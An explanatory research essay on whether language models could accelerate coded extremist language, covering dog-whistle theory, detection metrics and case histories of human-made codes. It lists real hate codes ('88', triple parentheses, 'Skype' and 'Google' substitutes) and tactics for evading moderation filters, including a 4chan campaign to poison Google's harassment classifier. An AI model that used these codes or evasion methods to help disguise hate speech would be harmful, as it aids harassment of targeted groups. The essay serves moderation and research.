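# Could language models speed up the creation of coded extremist language?

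## What coded extremist language is, and what speeding it up would mean

Coded extremist language has a hateful meaning that members of a group understand and most other people miss. The code can be an ordinary word, a number, an emoji or a photograph. Extremists use codes to recognise one another, to keep posting on platforms that remove open hatred, and to have an innocent explanation ready if anyone objects. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce new wording in seconds. This might make codes easier to invent, faster to spread or harder to catch, which are separate questions.

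One example of a code is the word "cosmopolitan", which most English speakers take to mean worldly or well travelled but an antisemitic audience takes to mean "Jewish". AJC's *cosmopolitan elite*, an entry in the American Jewish Committee's online glossary, describes how Soviet authorities under Stalin accused Jews of being "rootless cosmopolitans" and arrested and tortured them.

In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conference of nationalist thinkers in Washington that a powerful upper class with "cosmopolitan priorities" ran businesses and universities in the United States, "but their primary loyalty is to the global community". The Times of Israel's *Senator’s speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* (2019) reports that Hawley did not mention Jews, apart from an apparent reference to Jesus. Critics heard the old charge that Jews are an elite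 loyal only to each other. Hawley answered that he used "cosmopolitan" as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, for a person whose first allegiance is to all human beings. Nussbaum would not comment on the speech, but said people had often applied the word to Jews to imply disloyalty. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech but warned that some of its phrases might resonate with extremists. In St. Louis Jewish Light's *ADL criticizes Missouri senator for speech*, the League's regional director said she did not think Hawley was an antisemite.

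The word's second meaning is well documented, but the senator's intention is not. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the same speech to explain the mechanism. A speaker sends both a message and a signal of who the speaker is. Listeners in the in-group pick up both and understand the word to mean "Jewish", while everyone else picks up only the message and takes it literally. The literal reading gives the speaker plausible deniability, because they can claim they meant only that. Their denial doesn't establish what they meant, since an innocent speaker would say the same thing.

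### Kinds of coded language

Coded language, in the broad sense, is any expression whose intended meaning only some readers can recover. The narrower terms differ mainly in which readers miss that meaning.

| Kind | Intended readers | Who should miss the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle | An in-group, for the second meaning; the public, for the ordinary one | The public, and often moderators | "88" for "Heil Hitler" |
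| Algospeak | Any human reader | Automated moderation | "seggs" for "sex" |
| Euphemism | Everyone | Nobody | "passed away" for "died" |
| Slur | Everyone, the target included | Nobody | An openly abusive name for a group |

In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes two kinds of dog whistle. An overt code sends a clear message to people who know it. For example, "88" stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but on a sweatshirt it can also be a graduation year. A covert effect influences people without their noticing. Saul's example is a television advertisement from the 1988 US presidential campaign that never mentioned race but showed the face of William Horton, a Black man convicted of murder. Only overt codes have to be invented and learned, so language models might affect them most directly.

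Sources disagree about whether a dog whistle has to be secret. Saul (2018) quotes with approval the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition, in which the speaker designs an utterance to have two plausible readings and conceals one from the general audience. Language Log's *Non-toxic dog whistles?* objects that people who accuse a politician of dog-whistling usually have deniability or euphemism in mind, and that outsiders may understand the message. The disagreement matters for moderation because exposing a code ends its secrecy but may leave its deniability intact.

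Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe algospeak as an attempt to exclude machines while keeping the meaning clear to a broad human audience. They use "coded language" more narrowly, for wording so altered that most readers can no longer follow it. Whether readers can follow it depends on common ground, the knowledge that speaker and audience share and know they share. A string of emoji that regulars on a forum understand may be gibberish to a newcomer, so the same expression can be algospeak in one place and coded language in another.

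Most people who write this way are not extremists. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people use coded language to get past censors in authoritarian states, and that marginalised groups may use it to stay safe. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) describes TikTok creators altering sounds, spellings and gestures in response to moderation that falls disproportionately on speech by and about marginalised users. For example, a creator might write "le$bian" to keep a harmless video online.

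People with very different aims use the same coded expressions. Pro-Palestinian users have posted the watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag because they expected platforms to suppress the flag. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, 2025) lists the same emoji among those that far-right accounts on TikTok use to demean Black people. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) leaves intention out of its classification. It sorts expressions into 11 classes by how a writer hides the meaning and a reader recovers it (a changed spelling, a sound-alike, a metaphor, an emoji, a shift into another language), and puts algospeak, euphemism and deliberate obfuscation under one heading. This is a sensible way to find hidden meanings, but it cannot distinguish a neo-Nazi from a sex educator, and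 a platform that treats every disguised expression as suspect will remove a good deal of speech it has no reason to remove.

### The life of a code

A code begins when somebody makes up a term or gives an existing term a new hidden meaning. Members of the group then repeat a few of these terms and drop the others. Benzoni (2026) reports in *Lexical laundering*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that most of the vocabulary coined in places like the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, never catches on. The study's title refers to fringe terms entering mainstream speech with their in-group meaning intact.

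In the third stage, the term spreads. Benzoni identifies the carriers as people active on both fringe and mainstream platforms, such as regulars on the 4chan board who also post on X. Readers there pick up the term, often without knowing where it came from. Some users also teach codes openly. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe studied the comments under a TikTok video with 70 million views and found users explaining to others how to use the codes correctly. Such explanations build the shared understanding a code needs, but they also reveal its meaning to any moderator who reads the comments.

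Then outsiders recognise the code, and the group may replace it. Saul writes that the Horton advertisement's effect on racially resentful voters began to fade as soon as the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson drew attention to the part race played in it. Algospeak goes through these two stages much faster. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of it, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that when people write zeros for the letter o in a banned word, TikTok soon detects this and they move to something new.

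Real codes do not follow the five stages so neatly. Monitoring groups have publicly explained the coded use of "cosmopolitan" for years, but it is still in circulation because anyone who uses it can claim to mean the dictionary definition. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle of rise and decline in which users weigh the benefit they expect from a term against how easily they can deny its controversial meaning. On that account, a recognised code can survive as long as it remains deniable. A misspelling that exists only to get past a filter has no innocent meaning for its users to claim once it is recognised.

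### What "speeding up" would have to mean

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The original text probably includes both hateful posts and articles that expose the codes in them, and Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest both as reasons why GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could explain many dog whistles. Someone can therefore use such a model to generate a substitute for a word, and a moderator can use it to find out what an unfamiliar substitute probably means.

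A model might act on any stage of a code's life. It could supply more candidates at coinage, or a quick replacement after moderators catch on. It could also fill a platform with posts that use old codes, which would speed up spread without adding a single new term. People have never found it especially hard to think up a code word, though, so it is far from obvious that coinage was the slow step. The title question is easier to handle as four claims:

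1. Models can coin usable terms, which the intended readers decode and others miss.
2. Extremists use models for this purpose.
3. The resulting terms gain uptake, meaning that people other than the inventor adopt them.
4. Detection falls further behind as a result.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test the first in a laboratory by asking a model for terms and checking who understands them, but this would not show whether any extremist has made such a request. Evidence for the second could come from chat logs, reports from AI companies or forum posts in which people describe what they did. Even a full record of such requests would not settle the third claim, because most new terms fail to catch on, whoever coins them. A large supply of candidates from a model could matter if members of a group pick one in a thousand, but it might hardly matter if they pick terms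 for the standing of the person who posted them or for a well-timed joke.

Researchers can use large collections of posts to track how a coded term spreads, for example from a forum to X. They usually can't tell whether a person or a language model came up with the term, because nothing in the word itself shows that a model produced it.

The fourth claim is the easiest to mistake for something already proven, because detectors do miss coded language. Mendelsohn and colleagues, who also compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, found that a widely used toxicity detector rated hateful sentences as less toxic when a dog whistle replaced the plain name of a group. But people had coined those dog whistles, and in the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, a human researcher altered the sentences by hand. These results show that there is a gap in detection. To show that models widen it, a study would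 have to compare the gap over time, or between codes from models and codes from people, and also count the help that models give moderators. A term that spreads widely also becomes easier to notice, so the third claim, if true, could make the fourth less likely.

### How platforms look for codes, and how to score them

The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that a platform automatically removes, hides or flags. It is cheap to run and predictable, but it catches only strings that someone has already entered. It also ignores context, so a blocklist with "88" on it would catch prices, birth years and bus routes as well as neo-Nazi uses of the number.

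A classifier is a program that assigns a post to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Developers usually train one on thousands of examples that people have labelled. Perspective API, the detector in the experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues, estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find a text toxic, and the platform decides what score should trigger action. A classifier can generalise beyond exact words, but the labels it learned from predate newly coined terms. Some newer systems compare posts by meaning, using numerical representations called embeddings. Benzoni argues that these also fail when a term's innocent use is common enough, because the system then places the coded use among ordinary talk about food or entertainment.

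In model-based moderation, a platform gives a general-purpose language model a post and written instructions, such as a definition of hate speech, and asks it to judge the post. The platform can change the instructions without training a new system, and the model can use background knowledge about history or slang. However, the results shift with the wording of the instructions, a problem Firoozfar and colleagues set out to study. In practice, a platform may combine these tools by running a blocklist first, sending what it flags to a classifier or a language model, and leaving the doubtful cases to people.

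Researchers score all of them by precision, recall and F1. Suppose that 40 posts out of 1,000 contain a hateful code, and that a classifier flags 50 posts, of which 30 really contain it. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really contain the code, which is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of posts containing the code that the classifier flags, which is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 in this example. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either measure is poor. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 960 of the 1,000 posts.

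Benzoni's team searched more than 15 platforms and forums with about 1,000 keywords for antisemitism. Although the list had been built up over years of research, only 30 to 50 per cent of the matches were relevant, a precision of 0.3 to 0.5. The team then ran every match through a purpose-built language model, which reached an F1 of 0.87 against hand-labelled samples.

Precision also depends on how common the code is. If only 4 posts in 1,000 contained it, the classifier in the example would find 3 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct. Codes are rarely that uncommon in test collections. Firoozfar and colleagues searched for likely codes when they assembled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and almost 45 per cent of the posts contained some kind of hidden meaning, so a precision score from such a collection does not apply to a live feed.

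Recall has a worse problem, because calculating it requires knowing how many coded posts there are, and nobody has a complete list of codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues could only measure recall against their own glossary. A term that no outsider has recognised is either labelled "harmless" in the test data or missing from it. This matters for the fourth claim because, if models helped extremists replace their codes faster, recall on last year's labelled posts could stay the same while moderators caught a smaller share of hateful posts.

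## What theory predicts about cheaper codes

Linguists and philosophers who study dog whistles tend to treat a code as something a group has learned, and its wording as less important. If they are right, a language model that produces a thousand new words in a minute has done only the easier part, because a group still has to learn them. Mathematical models of when people hide their views point to the same conclusion, although they leave out the effort of inventing a signal.

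### One sentence, two messages

In 2014 Paul Ryan, then a Republican congressman, talked on a radio show about men in "inner cities" who did not work. *How dogwhistles work* (Henderson and McCready, 2018) uses the remark as an example of a dog whistle. According to *Models as dogwhistles*, some listeners heard only something vague about cities, while others heard Ryan allege that African Americans living there were lazy. Listeners could catch the allegation without agreeing with it, because opponents of racism know the stereotype too. Monitoring groups come to understand codes meant for other people in the same way.

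In *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready argue that the second message is mainly social meaning, which is what a speaker's choice of words reveals about them, much as an accent does. They model the exchange as a game in which the speaker chooses an expression by weighing how a mixed audience will react, and each listener infers what sort of person would choose it. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes this model as adding social meaning to an earlier account by the philosopher Justin Khoo, in which listeners infer the second message from beliefs they already hold.

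McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*, divides dog whistles into two types. Some only identify the speaker as a certain kind of person. With others, listeners who identify the speaker this way then read extra meaning into the sentence, for example by taking "inner cities" to mean "Black people".

McCready also argues that the hateful content cannot be part of a word's conventional meaning. If it were, speakers could not plausibly deny it, just as nobody can use a slur and plausibly claim to have meant nothing by it. But listeners don't infer the second message just from what the phrase refers to. If they did, any phrase for the same neighbourhoods would carry the same insinuation, and "central urban districts" doesn't. Some convention has to tie the message to those particular words, and McCready faults both Khoo and the philosopher Jennifer Saul for leaving this out. On this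 view, a newly invented term is not yet a dog whistle.

*Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) combines the distinction between overt and covert dog whistles with one between intentional and unintentional use. An overt, intentional example is George W. Bush's repeated statements that he opposed Dred Scott, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person could be a US citizen. These statements baffled most people, since hardly anyone defends the decision. Opponents of abortion understood that Bush was on their side, but only because right-wing commentators had for years brought up Dred Scott when they discussed abortion.

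Covert dog whistles depend even more on old associations, which a newly invented phrase lacks. Saul describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. One group read about "violent criminals" and the other about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted the answers only in the second group, where racial conservatives leaned towards prisons and racial liberals against them. The words "inner city" led people to apply their existing racial attitudes to a question about budgets, mostly without noticing.

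People can also pass on a dog whistle without knowing it. The 1988 Horton advertisement ran briefly in a small area, but television news replayed it repeatedly in stories about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles", which spread the original message whether or not the journalists understood it. If repetition can spread a message without intent, automated posts could also amplify an old phrase.

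### When hiding pays

*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models when people do better by hinting at who they are than by announcing it. Everyone in the model gains from working with similar people. An overt signal reaches a share *R* of the population and shows them whether the sender is similar to them or different. A covert signal reaches a smaller share *r*, and only among similar people.

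People then meet in one of two settings. Under free choice they can seek out partners they like, and overt signals always do better because they sort people more accurately. Under forced choice they have to deal with whoever is around, and being disliked harms them. Covert signals do better in this setting as long as enough people stay neutral towards strangers who have signalled nothing. If *s* is the share of similar people, the share who dislike such strangers must stay below (1 − *s*) / (1 − *sr*/*R*). If 10 per cent of people are similar, and a covert signal reaches a quarter as many of them as an overt one would (*r*/*R* = 0.25), the limit is about 92 per cent.

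When both settings matter, covert signals do best if similar people are rare, being disliked does a lot of harm and it is hard to choose partners. Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, find much the same conditions and add that "invisible" minorities, who seldom meet similar people by chance, should signal covertly more often. They mention hate speech as one subject their theory bears on. A neo-Nazi on a mainstream platform fits the conditions quite well, because sympathisers are few, many readers are hostile and a moderator can close the account. The conditions don't hold in a closed forum of fellow believers, so the model predicts that people there will talk openly.

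The payoffs in this model depend on who receives a signal and don't include the effort of inventing it, partly because Smaldino and colleagues assume that signals exist. In the model, therefore, making codes easier to invent changes people's incentive to use them only if it first changes who understands them.

A simpler version of the model makes that dependence easier to see. van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, compare the expected payoffs of the two strategies, over a fixed baseline:

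- Overt payoff = *R* × (insiders × benefit − outsiders × cost)
- Covert payoff = (*r*<sub>in</sub> × insiders × benefit) − (*r*<sub>out</sub> × outsiders × cost)

The sender gains from each insider who likes the message and loses from each outsider who dislikes it. From their experiment, they estimated *R* at 0.8, *r*<sub>in</sub> at 0.6 and *r*<sub>out</sub> at 0.5. If each like earns one cent and each dislike costs one cent, the overt and covert strategies both earn 1.6 cents in an audience of six insiders and four outsiders. If there are more outsiders, the covert strategy earns more.

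To apply the same formula to a new code, suppose, using made-up numbers, that one insider in ten understands it and no outsider does. With six insiders and four outsiders, the new code earns 0.6 cents, compared with 1.6 for a familiar covert message. More than a quarter of the insiders would have to understand the new code for it to match the familiar message. With four insiders and six outsiders, the new code earns 0.4 cents, while the familiar message loses 0.6. A new code therefore has some advantage before a hostile audience, but the gain is small because hardly anyone understands it.

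In the experiment, 481 politically engaged Americans chose which real tweets from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election to share with audiences of ten. When the number of political opponents in the audience rose from one to nine, participants shared about 0.7 more covert tweets per round but about 5.4 fewer tweets in total, so their main response was to share less. Raising the penalty for a dislike had no clear effect, perhaps because participants could lose at most an extra 20 cents. The tweets were ordinary partisan messages, and outsiders disliked some of the covert ones too. Extremists who risk being banned or losing a job have far more at stake, so the direction of the result is more useful here than its size.

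Covert signals can also become overt as outsiders learn them. Van der Does and colleagues give the anti-Biden catchphrase "Let's go Brandon" as a recent example. *Dynamics of covert signaling* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2024) models this process with outsiders who have a reason to learn the signals. The model has three possible outcomes, depending on the risks and burdens of detection. Under saturation, every signal becomes a stable convention. Under cycling, new signals replace old ones as outsiders learn them. Under suppression, informative signals never emerge. Faster coinage would seem to matter most under cycling, because the group keeps needing new signals.

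### The point at which readers lose the meaning

Disguising a message from a moderation system may also make it harder for its intended readers to understand. Fillies and colleagues formalise this trade-off with ideas from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who described conversation as a joint activity. Speakers and addressees rely on common ground and try to keep their combined effort low, while bystanders may overhear. In algospeak, the bystander is a moderation program. Every alteration makes more work for the addressee, but people who have talked to one another for a long time can cope with more alterations.

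Their model represents comprehension as a falling S-shaped curve. If *x* is the amount of alteration, the share of readers who still understand is roughly

*U*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*x* − *m*)</sup>)

where *m* is the amount at which half of them have lost the meaning and *k* sets how steeply the curve drops. Detection falls along a similar curve with its own midpoint. Fillies and colleagues use the name Majority Understandable Modulation for the point beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of the text. More common ground moves that point to the right, so a close-knit group can disguise its messages more heavily and still understand them. The best position for an evasive writer is wherever the share of readers who understand, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is highest.

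To test the model, the team wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. OpenAI's GPT-4o first had to recognise every sentence as misinformation and identify the six words that contributed most to that judgement. A human researcher then altered each sentence using seven strategies, each at five levels from about 10 to about 50 per cent, which produced 700 items. Seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. A reconstruction counted as successful if its similarity score was above 95 per cent.

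Code words, meaning ordinary words put to a new use, show a trade-off between evading detection and being understood. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, half of the statements escaped detection at about 2.7 code words, but half of the meaning was already lost at about 0.85. A single unfamiliar code word cut correct reconstruction to 40 per cent. At 2.7 code words the fitted comprehension curve is practically at zero, so a writer would lose the reader long before evading the detector. An appendix gives the detection figure as 3.7 instead of 2.7, which would widen the gap.

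The experiment used language models instead of human readers, and none of the content was extremist. Fillies and colleagues say that hate speech remains untested. The reconstruction task was also strict, because it required the exact word and a person can get the gist of a sentence without it. GPT-4o-mini also saw each sentence without the history a forum regular would know. A regular who had been using the code word for months would surely do better, as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not vary common ground and so could not measure how much difference it makes.

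It does describe fairly well the position of someone meeting a code for the first time, which is where every new term starts. Fillies and colleagues observe that people who move to a structured coded language have to spend effort both on developing it and on communicating its meaning to the intended audience. A language model could do much of the developing, but communicating the meaning depends on other people, who have to see the term, learn it and expect others to know it.

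### What more coinages would buy

Coining more terms gives a movement more working codes only if its members adopt more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members coin 1,000 terms in a year and 0.5 per cent survive, which leaves 5 working codes. Language models then raise the number of coinages to 10,000. If the survival rate holds, the movement ends up with 50 codes. If the limit is how many new terms members will bother to learn and repeat, it still ends up with 5, and the survival rate falls to 0.05 per cent.

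Corpus studies can replace the invented survival rate with measured ones, but these would come from codes that people coined. They would not settle which of the two cases applies, because the rate might not hold with ten times as many candidates. Under the signalling theories, the number of surviving codes is unlikely to grow in step with the number of candidates. A code is useful to the extent that other members already know it, so ten rival words for the same target would divide the audience, and each would reach fewer insiders than a single shared word. Past some point, extra candidates could even make it harder for a shared code to emerge.

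More choice might instead improve the group's codes without increasing their number. If the quality of coinages followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would on average lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, a modest improvement for ten times the output. Somebody also has to recognise the best candidate, and what makes a term good (a private joke, the right amount of innocence, good timing) may be hard to judge before the group has tried it. The calculation also assumes that a model's coinages are as good on average as people's, which laboratory tests would have to check.

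Suppose a code lasts six months, or about 180 days, from the first idea to the point where outsiders recognise it and the group moves on. If coining the term takes one day, making that step instant shortens the cycle by one day, or about 0.6 per cent. If members spend 60 days learning the term, halving that stage shortens the cycle by 30 days. These figures are again only illustrations, but if the real ones are at all similar, a model that explained or repeated codes would speed up the cycle far more than one that invented them.

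But explanation also helps moderators. In the payoff formula, it would raise both *r*<sub>in</sub> and *r*<sub>out</sub>. If a like and a dislike are worth the same, an equal rise in both benefits the speaker only if insiders make up more than half of the audience.

### Replacement, translation and private codes

A cycle shorter than six months may be more relevant. After a platform bans a term, the group needs a substitute quickly, and if moderators recognised each new term within a week, a day spent coining it would take up a seventh of the cycle. Members may also guess the substitute from context, because they still know the target, the old jokes and what people on the forum tend to say. GPT-4o-mini had little chance of doing this with isolated sentences.

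This seems the most plausible way for easier coinage of terms to matter, but it has a limit. Members have to settle on the same substitute, and those who log in once a fortnight will miss a term that lasted a week, so the group loses some of its own audience when terms change rapidly. If detection is too quick for any signal to become a convention, the situation starts to look like suppression in Dunivin and Smaldino's model, and a larger stock of replacements would not help much.

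Many codes depend on local knowledge that a language model's translation would not carry over. Even a perfect German translation of Bush's line about Dred Scott would mean nothing to a German opponent of abortion who didn't follow American arguments. The number 88 depends on H being the eighth letter of the alphabet, but the eighth letter in Russian is Ж, so a Russian reader has to learn the number as a foreign symbol. A model might suggest a local equivalent instead, but the local group would have to learn it like any other new code.

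Translating explanations of codes could help an international movement more than translating the codes themselves. Its members may already share targets, symbols and stories, and a model could add to that shared knowledge by translating a glossary or a long forum discussion. Moderators could use the same translations. Fillies and colleagues worked only in English and warn that strategies may vary across languages, so their thresholds are no guide to the effects of translation.

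Small groups can most easily establish the common ground that a private code needs, since a dozen people can agree on a word list in one message. In theory, then, they need little help from a model. In the simulations in *Signals of belonging* (Macanovic et al., 2024), norms of sending costless signals of group identity emerged easily in groups of all sizes. But a signal of membership is simpler than a vocabulary for discussing targets or plans, so a model might still save a small group some work on the vocabulary.

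Such a group has reason to use a code only where outsiders can read its messages, for instance in public comments or on a platform that scans for hate speech. If 200 small groups each used five terms of their own, moderators would face 1,000 codes, most of them too rare to show up in any training data. Nobody outside each group would learn its codes, so they would not help recruitment or add to the movement's public vocabulary. If codes become easier to invent, detection could therefore get harder even if no code spreads more widely, and a study that counted only popular terms would miss this.

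## Case histories of codes invented by people

Extremists were inventing codes long before language models were available. For several of these codes, journalists, researchers and monitoring groups have described who started the code, what prompted it, how other people learned it, how long it escaped notice and what replaced it. The records are uneven, but they give some actual figures for how long the stages from invention to replacement lasted.

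### Triple parentheses

In 2014 an American white supremacist podcast, The Daily Shoah, used an echo as a sound effect when someone mentioned a Jewish name. Other antisemites represented the echo in text by typing three pairs of parentheses around a name. *Echo (Parentheses)*, an entry in the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols, says the marks identify the person as Jewish to people "in the know". Putting them around a word such as "banker" changes its meaning to "Jewish banker". The symbol seems to have started as an in-joke among listeners, not as a way to evade a filter.

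Few people used the triple parentheses until the spring of 2016, when some antisemites began adding them to their replies to Jewish journalists. Mic's *The Neo-Nazi (((Echoes))) Symbol Is Officially Hate Speech* describes how, once somebody had tweeted a name in parentheses, others would flood the person named with abuse and death threats. The harassment probably taught newcomers the code, because anyone who saw several marked names could work out what they had in common. Outsiders had trouble searching for the code because search engines generally ignore punctuation.

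A simple browser extension also helped by putting the parentheses around any of 8,771 names on the web pages its users read. People had downloaded it about 2,500 times when Google removed it in June 2016. It automatically repeated an existing code rather than inventing one, years before the first chatbots that could write fluently.

The symbol therefore went largely unnoticed for about two years, although for most of that time it was more obscure than well disguised. Journalists at Mic exposed it in early June 2016, and the ADL added it to its database within a week. The publicity made it far more common. According to the ADL, thousands of activists and others put their own names in parentheses to show solidarity, and some turned the parentheses inside out for the same purpose. A marked name could now belong to a target or a protester. Antisemites then adopted the inverted version to indicate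 that they were not Jewish.

People kept using the triple parentheses hatefully after the symbol was exposed. Tuters and Hagen, in *US AND (((THEM)))*, quote a commenter on a far-right Facebook page who was still using it in July 2017. On 4chan's politics board, users put the parentheses around "them" to mean a vague, hostile elite. Tuters and Hagen argue that 4chan users tend to change or drop an expression once people on mainstream social media adopt it, so a code can fall out of use there without moderators intervening.

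### Company names in place of slurs

In September 2016, users of the same board decided to write "Google" in place of a slur for Black people. They were reacting to Conversation AI, a set of tools made by Google's sister company Jigsaw to detect online harassment. If enough of them used the code, they reasoned, the filter would learn to treat the word as abusive and Google would censor its own name. They called the plan Operation Google. Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online* traces the reaction to a thread titled "RIP alt-right trolls, SkyNet is coming for you", a reference to the hostile computer in the Terminator films.

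Mic's *4chan's new racist code* reports that a full list of substitutes appeared on 4chan on 21 September, so anyone who read it could learn the code. "Skype" stood for Jews, "Yahoo" for Mexicans and "Skittle" for Muslims, the last because Donald Trump Jr. had compared refugees to the sweets.

The Daily Dot's Andrew Couts argued that the users at first wanted everybody to know what the words meant, contrary to the many news reports that presented them as a secret way around censorship. The plan required this, because a filter would block "Google" only if the word had become a recognisable insult. New Statesman likewise described an attempt to turn the company's name into a slur. Kantrowitz reports in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* that some participants hoped to repeat what had happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and cited it as proof that racists could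 manipulate an AI system.

Journalists noticed the code in less than two weeks. The Next Web's *Racists are using these code-words online to avoid censorship* (2016) published the list on 2 October, 11 days after it appeared on 4chan. BuzzFeed News had already run Kantrowitz's article by then.

For *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected more than a million tweets containing one of six code words, starting on 23 September, and kept about a quarter of a million unique tweets in English. Use of the code peaked around 4 October. They connect the peak with the second presidential debate, but that debate was on 9 October. The peak came just after the first news reports, which may have introduced the code to people who had never visited 4chan. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because the campaign might have peaked in its second week anyway.

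They then labelled 1,999 tweets by hand, of which 1,048 used a code word to attack a group. The other 951 included ordinary mentions of Skype calls and tweets by people who used the code words to warn or criticise racists. A fairly simple classifier that looked only at which common words a tweet contained found 83 per cent of the hateful tweets, and 79 per cent of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Hateful tweets could be recognised by the words around the code words. They tended to contain "gas", "white", alt-right hashtags or the triple parentheses, and almost one in ten used the code words for both Black people and Jews.

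The classifier's precision would be far lower on ordinary Twitter traffic, where nearly everyone who writes "Skype" means the program. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless tweets, so if 50 in every 1,000 tweets were hateful, only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Magu and colleagues looked again at the accounts that used the code most and found no new terms replacing it. They concluded that people adopt new code words slowly, but their paper came out within six months of the campaign and so covers only a short period. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, 2017) still used "skypes", "googles" and "yahoos" as examples of hate codes more than a year after the campaign began. People had little need for new words if the old ones still worked, or if most of them had lost interest in the joke.

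### The renamings of the boogaloo movement

Supporters of the loose, anti-government boogaloo movement in the United States expect or want a second civil war. They call that war "the boogaloo", a joke on the title of the 1984 breakdancing sequel *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*. Some preferred sound-alikes such as "big luau", which is why they wore Hawaiian shirts to protests (Fortune, 2020). VICE News' *The Boogaloo Bois Are All Over Facebook* reports that supporters were using such codes on Facebook by January 2020, before many experts on extremism had heard of the movement.

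In April the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, published a list of 125 boogaloo groups on Facebook. Many groups then replaced "boogaloo" and its sound-alikes in their names with words like "liberty" or with "[redacted]". On 30 June Facebook banned hundreds of groups and pages, though not every mention of the word. Within days supporters had renamed the movement after news organisations, especially CNN, and told one another to say "fiesta" instead of "luau". The project's *Facebook's Boogaloo Problem* counted 110 groups created after Facebook announced the ban, at least 18 of them on the day of the announcement.

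Members of the boogaloo movement taught each other the new names with memes and instructions. ADL's *Boogaloo, Rebranded* (2020) quotes a widely shared post that began, "We understand relearning all this sucks", and argued that the movement had to adapt to survive. Some group administrators told members which words to avoid, including replacements that were only a few weeks old. In one group, disguised as a fan club for a children's film, the first post linked to an article about boogaloo code words, so members could learn the codes from an article that exposed them.

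The new names spread quickly among people who already knew the movement. A group called "CNN bois" gained over 9,000 members in the first week of July before Facebook deleted it. A Libertarian Party vice-presidential candidate soon used the phrase on Twitter.

It is harder to tell how much the renaming protected the groups. By late July, 39 of the 125 groups from April were still active. Some had changed their names, but "Nashville Boogaloo Boys" had kept its name and was also still active, which suggests that Facebook's enforcement was weak whatever the groups called themselves. Newcomers could also find groups without knowing their current names, because Facebook's recommendation system kept suggesting boogaloo groups to users. Tech Transparency Project found many of the 110 new groups through these recommendations.

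A year after the ban, ADL found supporters on Facebook again, under names so obscure that visitors could recognise the movement only from the posts. One page was named after a type of barbecue grill. The new groups were typically far smaller than those of 2019 and 2020 and posted less. The obscure names may have kept newcomers away as well as moderators, but the bans had also broken up established groups, and many supporters had moved to other platforms.

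### Islamic State supporters' broken text

Ayad (2020), in *The Propaganda Pipeline*, followed a network of Islamic State supporters on Facebook for 87 days in the spring and summer of 2020. He and his colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 288 accounts. Many of the users put punctuation inside words to keep automated systems from recognising them, a technique Ayad calls "broken text". They used it mainly in posts that directed readers to propaganda elsewhere.

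Nobody knows who began using broken text, a form of algospeak plainly meant to get past Facebook's software. According to Facebook, 99 per cent of the terrorist posts it removed were found by this software before any user reported them. Newcomers had nothing to learn, because anyone who reads Arabic can ignore the punctuation.

Ayad reports that posts in broken text often lasted longer than others, but doesn't say how much longer. The same supporters also disguised the branding on their videos and took over other people's accounts, so the broken text may not be the only reason the posts lasted. It also did not protect most of the accounts. Facebook told the researchers that its own counter-terrorism procedures had removed 250 of the 288.

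This simple trick kept working after researchers had described it. DFRLab's *Accounts on Facebook, TikTok spread ISIS call for violence against Jewish targets* (November 2023) found Facebook accounts still adding punctuation and spaces to propaganda. *Exploit and Evade to Remain and Expand* (Ayad, 2023) also lists text manipulation among the tactics that supporters had kept using since 2020. Daniel Klug's observation that TikTok soon catches zeros in place of the letter o evidently does not hold for every platform and language. Publishing a description of the trick helps only if the platform changes its software, and text can be broken up in more ways than a blocklist can easily cover.

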